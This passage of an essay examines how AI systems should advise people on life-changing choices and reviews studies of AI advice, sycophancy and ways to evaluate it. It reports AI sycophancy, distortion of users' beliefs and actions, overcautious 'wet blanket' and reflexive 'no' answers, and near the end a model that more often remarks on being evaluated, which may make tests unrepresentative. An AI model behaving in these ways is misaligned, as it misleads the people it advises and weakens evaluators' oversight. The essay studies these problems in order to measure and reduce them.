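The most relevant part of OpenAI's new Model Spec, quoted at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), deals with what users would want if they thought more carefully. The model may consider how a user would respond to relevant information or a chance to reflect, and may bring these up. It may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. This is close to the argument for declining to estimate an informed choice. But OpenAI's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email, and that person's values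 are the same after they calm down. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show a model how to handle difficult cases, and the email example has the same weakness.

Mowshowitz also contrasts the Spec's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. A model trained that way would have to work out what a good adviser would do for each user, which might well mean answering one and declining to answer the next. That avoids the crudeness of the boyfriend rule, but users would find it harder to predict the response.

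*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, is the draft most in favour of recommending an option. It suggests text that companies could add to the documents describing how their AI should behave. The AI should ask whatever it needs to, then give a recommendation if the user wants one and it has enough context. It remains "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". The author spent only a couple of days on the problem and calls the conclusions very tentative.

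In one of Forethought's invented conversations, an executive has to divide computing power between several teams. The AI first asks whether such an important decision should be made in one meeting. When the executive replies that there is no time for anything else, the AI leans towards one team and says that this partly reflects a view about what is good for society, not only for the company. In another conversation, a product manager wants to leave their job. The AI asks what is behind the restlessness and offers some options, but doesn't recommend any of them.

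"Enough context" is a workable condition for dividing up computing power, but it is ambiguous when someone is deciding whether to have a first child. If the assistant must know which life would be better for the 34-year-old, it will never have enough context. If it only needs to see which option best fits the person's stated priorities, half an hour of conversation might be enough. Forethought doesn't distinguish between these readings, and an assistant that confuses them will either refuse to recommend anything to anyone or answer far too confidently.

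### Why refusing can be paternalistic

The 34-year-old is an adult who has asked a direct question. Suppose the assistant has read everything they have written about the choice and leans one way. If it hides this because it thinks people should make such decisions unaided, it imposes its own view of good decision-making on someone who has asked for its opinion. People ask friends, priests and sometimes strangers what they would do, and they can usually still reject the advice.

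Miller's counsellors don't say whether a client should have children, but the client knows that counselling works this way and can ask someone else. A general-purpose assistant has no such understanding with its users unless it creates one. Some users may also have nobody else to ask, for instance because they have just moved to a new country or everyone they know has a stake in the answer.

An assistant that keeps its view to itself may influence the person anyway. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, chatbots shifted people's priorities towards a personal focus even though they were instructed not to recommend an action or advocate any values. People mainly came to value achievement and similar goals more. Their ratings of the chatbot did not predict whose priorities shifted, so users' impressions are a poor check on this kind of influence. If the assistant openly recommends an option, the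 user at least knows what to be wary of. But the recommendation may add to the hidden influence instead of replacing it, since the assistant still chooses which considerations to mention.

All this assumes that the assistant has a view to withhold. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. The researchers asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity that fights malaria. When they put the question directly to ChatGPT-5.5, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When the same model advised people in live conversations, the donations it suggested averaged about £37, almost the same as the £36 that human advisers suggested. The researchers think the model came to resemble the people it was talking to by accommodating their point of view.

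So the model gave at least two answers to "What would you do?", depending on how the question reached it. Neither answer had consequences for the model, because a model gives up no money when it donates £97 and would not be kept awake by a baby.

Even so, an assistant can usually offer something reliable. It may be able to see that the 34-year-old's stated priorities favour one option, that a plan rests on a mistake about parental leave, or that a particular next step makes sense whichever way they decide. Withholding these observations when someone asks for advice would be paternalistic. But the assistant has no reliable view on which life would be better for them overall, and inventing one to seem frank would create false confidence.

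### Why an answer can carry too much weight

People may trust an AI's recommendation more than its content justifies. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations on each measure, a large difference. Yet the two kinds of adviser suggested nearly the same donations. Some of the extra trust may have been justified, because the AI advisers wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the humans, and gave reasons far more often.

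The AI endorsed what the person was already doing or planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People who thought the advice agreed with them tended to find the adviser less manipulative, whether it was an AI or a human. If the 34-year-old has been hinting at a preference for weeks, they may be least suspicious of a recommendation that merely repeats it.

Recommending an option is riskier when the person is torn. Someone with a strong preference can dismiss a bad recommendation, but when the reasons on each side are close to balanced, even a little trust in the assistant's opinion may be enough to decide the choice, although that opinion contains no new information about either life.

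A disclaimer may not help much. *Deflecting the Value Compass* describes earlier experiments in which people wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side of a debate. Their attitudes moved towards that side, mostly without their noticing, and warning them did not reduce the effect. Adding "but I'm only an AI" to a recommendation about whether to have children could therefore do little to weaken its influence.

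Giving reasons seems more promising. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) mentions an experiment in which people adopted an AI's moral advice less often when it came with bad justifications. So people look at the reasons and don't simply obey. This protection is limited, because a current model can write a plausible justification for either choice in a few seconds. The assistant therefore needs to give reasons the 34-year-old can check against their own experience, such as one based on something they said about their weekends.

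### What the trials found

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports the trial that comes closest to ordinary use. In the study, led from the UK AI Security Institute, 2,302 people chosen to represent the UK population each talked for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, a model that has since been superseded. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

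People did not become much more careful when more was at stake. The researchers used AI models to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. Even when the stakes were high or very high, more than 60% of people said they had followed the advice. Giving the model information about the user raised the overall share who said this from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect was small, but the model had only some questionnaire answers, and an assistant with years of someone's conversations would know far more.

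The 75.6% doesn't show how often the advice changed what people did, because the trial didn't record what they would have done otherwise. A man who already meant to ring his sister, and whose chatbot told him to, counts as having followed its advice. The control group doesn't solve this, because it shows how often people follow suggestions about hobbies, not how often they would have dealt with their problem unprompted. The trial also relied on people's own reports of what they did.

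The researchers detected no lasting benefit from the advice. Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had chatted about hobbies, and at the follow-up the two groups felt about the same. People who followed the advice reported feeling better, but so did people who followed advice about their hobbies. Motivated people may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better.

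This result weakens the claim that people need an AI's advice for their own good. But no group in the trial had an assistant that declined to advise, so the result doesn't show that people would do as well with one. The nearest comparison was between concrete and more general advice, which didn't reliably differ in how many people followed it or in its effect on their well-being. A follow-up after three weeks would also be far too early to judge a decision about having a child, even if well-being scores could settle whether it was a good one.

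To measure influence properly, researchers need to know which way people were leaning beforehand. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, recorded this for 1,500 people, who each completed ten of 30 mostly economic tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. After saying which way they leaned, people either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom expected this to push people with opposite leanings further apart.

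Instead, their choices converged by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that even a flattering reply often mentioned something the person had overlooked. When they made the chatbot more sycophantic, people's choices converged less, but were still no further apart than those of people who decided alone.

This is good news for decisions about investing money, but less clearly so for the decision to have a child. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. In tasks that depended on people's preferences, it raised their confidence that they had chosen well by the same amount, but the researchers could not directly check whether they had. In a transformative choice, a rise in confidence that can't be checked is a warning sign. An investor can also move a little towards the middle, but there is no middle option between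 having a child and not having one. If advice weakens people's leanings about parenthood, some of them will make the opposite choice.

The donation experiment found no such movement. People who talked to an AI gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, since its figures are compatible with AI advice lowering donations by about £10. The amount people planned to give before the conversation strongly predicted the amount they gave.

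Most people can follow an AI's advice without it changing what they do, probably in part because assistants often advise people to do what they already intended. That can't be the whole explanation, because Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that advice did move people. A surprising recommendation about parenthood might therefore have more influence than a predictable one, though nobody has tested this.

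| Study | What people were deciding | What changed | How far it applies to a transformative choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | What to do about their own problems | 16 points more people said they followed the advice than after a chat about hobbies | Closest of the four, but most problems were fairly minor |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Mostly economic tasks | Choices drew together | Weakly, because the tasks were small and did not change anyone's life |
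| Maier and colleagues | How to divide a possible £97 | No detectable change | Weakly, for the same reason |
| *Deflecting the Value Compass* | What to advise strangers with real dilemmas | Values shifted by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, then largely shifted back | Shows that values can move, but nobody was deciding about their own life |

None of these studies followed anyone through a decision like having a child, and neither did the trial of simulated future selves.

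The shift in values had almost disappeared by the participants' next task. If that also holds for people's own decisions, the shift matters little to someone who thinks about parenthood for a year, but a great deal to someone who resigns the morning after asking for advice. The effects of deliberate persuasion may last longer. *Deflecting the Value Compass* describes an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements changed those judgements, and the effect lasted two weeks. Neutral chats had no such effect. A recommendation supported by arguments looks more like the persuasive chats than the neutral ones.

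### One adviser for millions of people

A friend who thinks everyone should have children gives bad advice to only a few people. But ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann, so even a slight bias in its advice could affect many lives without being noticeable in any single conversation.

Suppose that a million people who are torn about having a child ask for advice, and that the advice decides the matter for 2% of them, or 20,000 people. If each asks a different friend, and the friends are equally likely to favour having a child or not having one, about 10,000 people will choose each option. The two groups would typically differ by about 140 people, the square root of 20,000. If they all ask one assistant that slightly favours parenthood, all 20,000 could choose to have a child.

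Real friends grew up in the same culture and may share its opinions about families, so their biases only partly cancel out. Assistants' advice also varies somewhat between users. The £37 suggestions in the donation experiment show how much a model can adapt to the person it is talking to, and an assistant that echoed every user would not push them all in the same direction.

Still, in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, chatbots from three companies all moved people's priorities in much the same direction. Switching to a competitor's product therefore might not give the 34-year-old a truly independent second opinion. But the advice participants later wrote did not become detectably more alike, so a shared shift in priorities need not lead everyone to the same choice.

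Making people's choices more similar can be good, as when advice corrects a common misunderstanding about how a pension works. But people differ over having children partly because they want different things from life, and it would be a loss if an adviser reduced those differences. A government that wanted more births, or a company that wanted to please that government, could also adjust a single assistant much more easily than it could persuade a million people to advise their friends differently.

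OpenAI says it cares less about how long people spend with ChatGPT than about whether they leave having done what they came for. Such a commitment addresses one commercial temptation, to keep people using the product longer, but it wouldn't prevent a model from picking up an unintended preference for parenthood in training.

People who seek advice from AI could also consult other people less. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI every day for five days. They found that seeking advice from AI can affect how willing people are to seek it from other people, and that many of the changes over time came more from repeated use than from personalisation. If assistants make people ask their friends less often, those people will also hear less of the disagreement between friends that keeps any one bias in check.

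Refusing to answer isn't neutral at this scale either. For someone without children, doing nothing means remaining childless for now, and possibly for good. An assistant that leaves a million people undecided will affect how many of them become parents, just as one with an opinion will. But an assistant that advises so many people shouldn't have a standing preference for or against having children. It should base any recommendation on what the person has told it, so that people with opposite priorities get opposite answers.

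### When to recommend, and how to word it

An assistant can reasonably recommend an option when the following conditions hold:

- The person has asked for a view and isn't in a crisis. Nobody needs an unrequested opinion on whether they should reproduce.
- They have already given their own reasons in their own words. The assistant then has something to work from, and the person has something to compare its answer with.
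- The recommendation rests on facts, on priorities the person has stated, or on a ranking that their present and likely future values share. If it depends on how much a future self should count, the assistant can say which way it would lean on each assumption, but the person has to choose between them.
- Someone with the opposite priorities would get the opposite recommendation. If they wouldn't, the assistant is expressing a preference about how people in general should live.
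- The reply gives the main reason and what would reverse it.
- Anyone whose cooperation the plan requires has had a say, or the reply makes clear that the recommendation depends on them.

The assistant should also word its advice more cautiously the harder a choice is to undo. When an option is irreversible, the assistant can often be firm about the next step but should be much less firm about the final decision. Even advice about the next step needs care, because "wait another year" is also a recommendation, and for some people waiting would make the decision for them.

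These conditions often allow a plain answer. Suppose an engineer has a job offer in Canada. She has said several times that being near her sick father matters more to her than anything else right now. Leaving the job within two years would be expensive, and the firm has said she could start a year later. She asks what the assistant would do.

> I'd ask to start next year. You've said that being near your father matters most to you right now, and this contract would make it expensive to come home if he got worse. You could wait without losing the job, as long as the firm agrees to that in writing. I'd change my mind if he told you he'd rather you went now, so it's worth asking him.

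Emigrating might transform her, and the assistant can't predict how she would feel about Canada after ten years there. The recommendation doesn't require that prediction, because it concerns only the coming year and rests on something she has said repeatedly. She can see that basis and reject the recommendation if the assistant has misunderstood her. It would be silly to answer her with another list of pros and cons.

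The 34-year-old's case is different. They have met the first two conditions, but their reasons are close to balanced and the answer depends on how they regard a change in their own values. The assistant can still say quite a lot:

> I won't have to live with either choice, so what I'd do isn't worth much. Your reasons look closely balanced to me. You still miss your free weekends, but the Saturdays went well and your partner has offered to work four days a week. I think it comes down to how you feel about becoming someone who might mind losing those weekends less. I'd lean towards having a child if you'd welcome that change, and against it if it feels like losing part of yourself. I can't tell you which way to feel, and I'm not predicting that either choice would make you happier. I'm surer that it would help to ask a doctor, before you put this off again, what waiting another year or two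 would mean for whoever would carry the pregnancy. You'll want to know that whichever way you're leaning. I also hope you'll try my reasoning on your partner before you rely on it, because I've only heard your side.

The assistant answers the question without claiming to know which life would turn out better. It says which option it leans toward for each way the person might feel about changing, and they can check its reasons because those reasons come from what they told it. It also suggests that they talk to their partner, who knows them and would have to get up at night too.

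The reply could still influence the person. "Losing part of yourself" is more striking than "welcome that", and a tired reader may remember only one half. The reply also treats one question as decisive when the person may think something else is, such as what they would owe a child. If they say so, the assistant should drop its framing immediately.

The 34-year-old may write back, "No, just pick one." By then the assistant has told them everything it has grounds for, so any pick would be arbitrary, even if it gave reasons. It can say so and suggest tossing a coin if they only want to break the tie. People are unlikely to treat a coin toss as wise advice, and many in Levitt's experiment felt free to ignore theirs. If the result disappoints the 34-year-old, they have learned something about what they want today, without having to believe that the toss was based on any knowledge of them.

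## Testing an assistant's advice for bias and overreach

The 34-year-old sees only their own conversation, so if the assistant slightly favours parenthood, or agrees too readily with whatever they seem to want, they have nothing to compare its replies with. A developer can look for either problem across thousands of conversations, and an outside evaluator can put many versions of the same question to the assistant.

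### Sycophancy in real requests for guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) starts from a random sample of a million conversations in March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. In 37,657 of these, or about 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health made up 27% of these requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and money 11%. The requests are sorted by topic, so these figures do not show how many of the choices were transformative.

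An automatic grader, itself a Claude model, then classified Claude's responses as sycophantic or not, based on whether Claude pushed back, kept to its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It flagged sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. One typical fault was agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

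Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships based on the ways people push back. During training, Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution. To test the new models, Anthropic gave them the opening of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic and presented the earlier replies as the new model's own, which makes it harder to change course. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it improved in other areas too. Much else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the improvement.

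The 9% figure is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how common flattery is. The UK AI Security Institute found that a sycophancy score depends much more on the choice of grader than on the topic. Other measures also give much higher figures. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, reported by The Decoder, people endorsed a user's actions 39% of the time, while all eleven AI models did so at least 38 percentage points more often.

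An assistant can also score low on sycophancy and still give bad advice on a transformative choice. If it tells the 34-year-old "You shouldn't have a child" and repeats this when they object, it avoids flattery but claims to know something it doesn't. If they reply that it has misunderstood what they care about, it should change its position.

Anthropic acknowledges that good guidance must also preserve people's autonomy, and says it has begun to monitor this in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. In an April 2026 card, Anthropic evaluates adherence to the constitution along separate dimensions. That is better than a single score, which could rise even if respect for autonomy fell. Anthropic reports particularly high overall adherence for the later Claude Opus 5, but readers can't tell from that result how the model treats someone who is torn about having a child.

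Reducing flattery can also make a model too negative. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are overly discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The tone of such a reply could be enough to put a hesitant 34-year-old off parenthood.

### Three kinds of distortion

A study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 comes closer to measuring respect for autonomy. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For the 34-year-old, these might look like this:

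- Reality distortion: the assistant assures them that their partner, who says they would be content either way, secretly wants a child.
- Value judgement distortion: they let the assistant decide whether it is selfish to prefer a childless life.
- Action distortion: they send their partner a message that the assistant wrote, announcing a decision in words that don't express what they feel.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. If people held 100 million conversations a day with an assistant, though, 0.076% would be 76,000. When Sharma and colleagues included moderate cases, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

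Most of these figures describe what a conversation could lead to. Signs that it had happened were even rarer, at 0.048% for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Some users who had sent messages drafted by the AI later said things like "it wasn't me".

The ratings depend partly on what the user does. Someone who regularly asks "what should I do" can count as a moderate case of action distortion, so the 34-year-old's "Just tell me what you would do" might count against even a careful reply. Evaluators testing for overreach should therefore rate the assistant's replies separately from the user's requests. The definition of distorted value judgements is harder to apply, because it compares a person's judgements with their own values, which a transformative choice may change.

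### Why approval is a poor training signal

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, and those signs often included regret. People seem to mark down harm they notice, but they often don't notice that they have been influenced.

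Developers have often trained assistants by building a preference model, which predicts which of two replies people would prefer, and then training the assistant to write replies that the model scores highly. If people prefer "Yes, you'd be a wonderful parent" to "I can't work that out", the assistant may learn to write the first.

Sharma and colleagues tested how strongly one preference model favors overreach. They wrote 360 prompts that invited overreach, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Choosing from more replies made little difference to how often the winning reply overreached, even though the preference model had been trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might do worse, although they apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated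 a more careful reply.

People also rate advice about a transformative choice before they can know how the choice turns out. The 34-year-old would rate the reply within minutes, before learning what it is like to be a parent or to be childless at 60. After a year of indecision, they might give a thumbs up out of relief at getting an answer. They also can't mark the reply down for leaving out a fact they have never heard of, or for giving advice that would have been the opposite if they had worded the question differently.

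### Asking the question in reverse

An evaluator can test whether wording changes an assistant's advice by asking the same question in opposite forms. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) did this with moral dilemmas in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* and compared the models' answers with people's. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of them also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

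The third of their four studies used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people, but ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models. 404 Media also reports that, on questions about helping others, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a job you hate that helps a lot of people.

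These models are now old, and an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, found that GPT-4o did not share the others' tendency to answer "no". But the likely cause of the biases, training models as chatbots, is still relevant. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) explains that the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The one trained as a chatbot showed both biases. The version without that training did not, and neither did one trained on data from psychology experiments. Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that people's ratings of replies are not enough to detect such biases, and that developers need to test for inconsistent answers.

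Here is how the test would work for the 34-year-old, with invented results. An evaluator gives an assistant the same background 1,000 times and asks, "Should I have a child?", allowing only yes or no. It says yes 40% of the time. The evaluator then asks, "Should I remain childless?", another 1,000 times, and it says yes 38% of the time. Every answer favours one life or the other, so the two rates should add up to 100%:

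points due to wording = 100 − (40 + 38) = 22

The assistant favours having a child 40% of the time when asked the first question and 62% when asked the second, since saying no to remaining childless means having a child. Chance would explain only about 4 points of that 22-point difference. If the bias towards "no" is equally strong in both questions, it lowers the rate of "yes" answers to each by 11 points. Without it, the assistant would say yes to having a child 51% of the time and yes to remaining childless 49% of the time. An evaluator who had asked only the first question would have thought the assistant leaned against parenthood, when it was almost evenly split.

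The sum of the two rates can be misread in three ways. First, "have a child" may suggest soon and "remain childless" may suggest for good, so an adviser who thinks the person should wait could consistently say no to both. Adding "by the time I'm 40" to each question fixes this. Second, if the assistant is free to answer "it depends", the rates can add up to less than 100% without any bias. The evaluator then has to count such replies separately, or have graders who can't see the question judge which life each reply favours. Third, the rates can add up to 100% even if the assistant favours one option, for example if it says yes to having a child 10% of the time and to remaining childless 90% of the time. The evaluator can test whether that leaning comes from the user's situation by giving the user the opposite priorities and seeing whether the advice reverses.

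A single pair of questions also can't distinguish a bias towards "no" from a bias towards inaction. That takes four questions, a pair for each of two defaults. Suppose an engineer's employer might transfer her to Canada. In one version she stays unless she applies, in the other she goes unless she objects, and everything else is the same.

| Question | Consistently favours going | Always says "no" | Always favours inaction |
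|---|---|---|---|
| She stays unless she applies: "Should I apply?" | Yes | No | No |
| She stays unless she applies: "Should I let the chance pass?" | No | No | Yes |
| She goes unless she objects: "Should I object?" | No | No | No |
| She goes unless she objects: "Should I let it go ahead?" | Yes | No | Yes |

The employer has to set the default. If the engineer had arranged the transfer herself, that would be evidence that she wanted to go, and an adviser could reasonably take it into account.

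In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, using the equivalent of the first and third questions on 218 moral dilemmas. In one version of a dilemma, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if you ask. In the other, the friend will do it unless you stop them. Answering "no" to both leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second. The eight main models answered "no" to both versions in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas. In a further test, the figure was 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Grok 4.3. Inaction always meant answering "no", so some of these answers may reflect a bias toward saying "no" rather than toward inaction.

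Lee and colleagues had picked dilemmas on which AI personas representing different schools of ethics disagreed. The eight models averaged 30% on these, compared with 17% on a random selection. The higher figure may better predict how they would handle a choice where good reasons conflict, but none of the dilemmas tested personal advice about a transformative choice. Some models also made the opposite error, saying "yes" to both versions. Gemini 2.0 Flash did this 23% of the time, although it had the lowest rate of double "no" answers, at 6%.

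The attempts to fix the problem had mixed results:

| Instruction to the model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 30.0% | 6.2% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% |
| State a moral principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, then answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, then answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% |

Telling a model to imagine the reversed situation made the bias much worse, possibly because the model first settled on an answer and then defended it. A developer therefore can't replace the test with an instruction to consider the question from both sides. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' judgements were sensitive even to whether the options were called "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". An evaluator should vary the labels and their order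 too. Otherwise, a model that favours the first option may appear to have a preference about children.

### A check for each stance

The reversed question works best when an assistant gives a verdict, but most of the replies recommended so far do not give one. Each stance can go wrong in a different way, so each needs its own check.

To test how an assistant handles outcome data, the evaluator can give it the same finding in two forms, "80% of parents are satisfied" and "20% of parents are not", and have graders judge whether one reply is more encouraging. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* describes a test in which GPT-4, playing various clinicians, recommended a lung cancer operation in 75% of its replies when given survival figures, but in only 12% when given the same results as mortality figures.

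The evaluator should check whether the assistant favours happy endings when it selects personal accounts. The evaluator could give it 100 real accounts by parents who had been undecided about having a child, 60 of them glad they had one and 40 not, and ask it 200 separate times to pick four. If the assistant ignored how things turned out, about 480 of the 800 accounts it picked would come from glad parents, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 30. If 640 did, the assistant would be favouring happy endings. The evaluator should also compare every quotation with the original, since invented accounts would invalidate the test.

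When the assistant frames a choice as revelation, the evaluator can replace "having a child" and "staying childless" in its replies with "life A" and "life B", assigning the labels at random. The evaluator also removes other clues, such as "baby". Readers then say which life sounds more attractive. If they pick parenthood much more than half the time across many replies, the wording favors parenthood.

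If a test only checks whether an assistant declines to estimate what a person would choose if informed, the assistant can pass by refusing every question. The evaluator therefore needs two sets of questions. In the first, a missing fact would very probably settle the choice, such as a visa rule that stops a husband from working abroad, and the assistant should answer. In the second, the choice depends on how much weight to give the person's future self, and the assistant should decline to estimate. The evaluator should report both kinds of mistake, since too many refusals in the first set suggest paternalism and too many estimates in the second suggest false confidence.

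If the assistant is helping someone reason, the evaluator can count which of the person's reasons it asks about, much as the 1966 analysis did with Carl Rogers's transcripts. In every message, a simulated user gives one reason for each possible life, in random order and with similar emphasis. An assistant that asks about loneliness 70 times and travel 30 times is steering the user. The deletion test from the goal-displacement benchmark can then show whether the questions give the user any practical help.

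These checks assume that the assistant behaves in tests as it does with real users, which is becoming harder to take for granted. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that statements about being evaluated appear significantly more often in the model's output than in that of earlier models. A simulated user who gives one reason for each side in every message would look suspicious. Evaluators can make tests more realistic by building them from conversations that people have agreed to share, as Anthropic did in its test of sycophancy.

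### What transcripts cannot show

A complete record of a conversation does not show what would have happened without it. Anthropic says it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned another source of support, such as family, friends or a professional, which might have mattered more than Claude. Trials in which people report whether they followed an AI's advice also do not show what they would have done without it.

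Transcripts also miss most regret. Sharma and colleagues found no clear case of a user's value judgements becoming distorted, but they could detect one only if the user noticed the distortion and said so in the same conversation. Someone who comes to regret parenthood when their child is eight is unlikely to return to an old chat to report it, and the developer will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

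Suppose a developer follows up with people ten years after an assistant advised them on whether to have a child. One assistant had talked 100 undecided people into having a child, and 90 of them are glad. Another had talked 100 similar people out of it, and 85 of them are glad. The developer can't conclude from this that the first assistant gave better advice, because each group is judging by values that its own life has helped to form. Nor can the developer conclude that either assistant behaved well, because both pushed people who were torn, and satisfaction rates don't measure that.

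Regret is just as hard to interpret. A parent may have decided carefully, for their own reasons and with accurate facts, and still regret the decision because their child's illness or a divorce made life much harder than anyone could have expected. Another may have no regrets only because parenthood changed their values in a way that would have horrified them beforehand. If a follow-up survey used regret to judge the advice, the first case would count as a failure and the second as a success.

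A developer can learn more by asking earlier, a few weeks after the conversation, before the choice has changed the person's values much. It could ask the 34-year-old whether they can still explain their reasons without looking at the chat, whether they have since learned something the assistant should have told them, and whether their partner thinks those reasons sound like them.

Long-term follow-up is still useful for questions that don't depend on those values. A parent of an eight-year-old can say whether the assistant's estimate of childcare costs was badly wrong, or whether it withheld something they had asked for. They may have forgotten the details, so the developer would need their permission to keep the original conversation. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they receive guidance. For a transformative choice, interviewers should ask what the assistant said and did as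 well as whether the person is happy.
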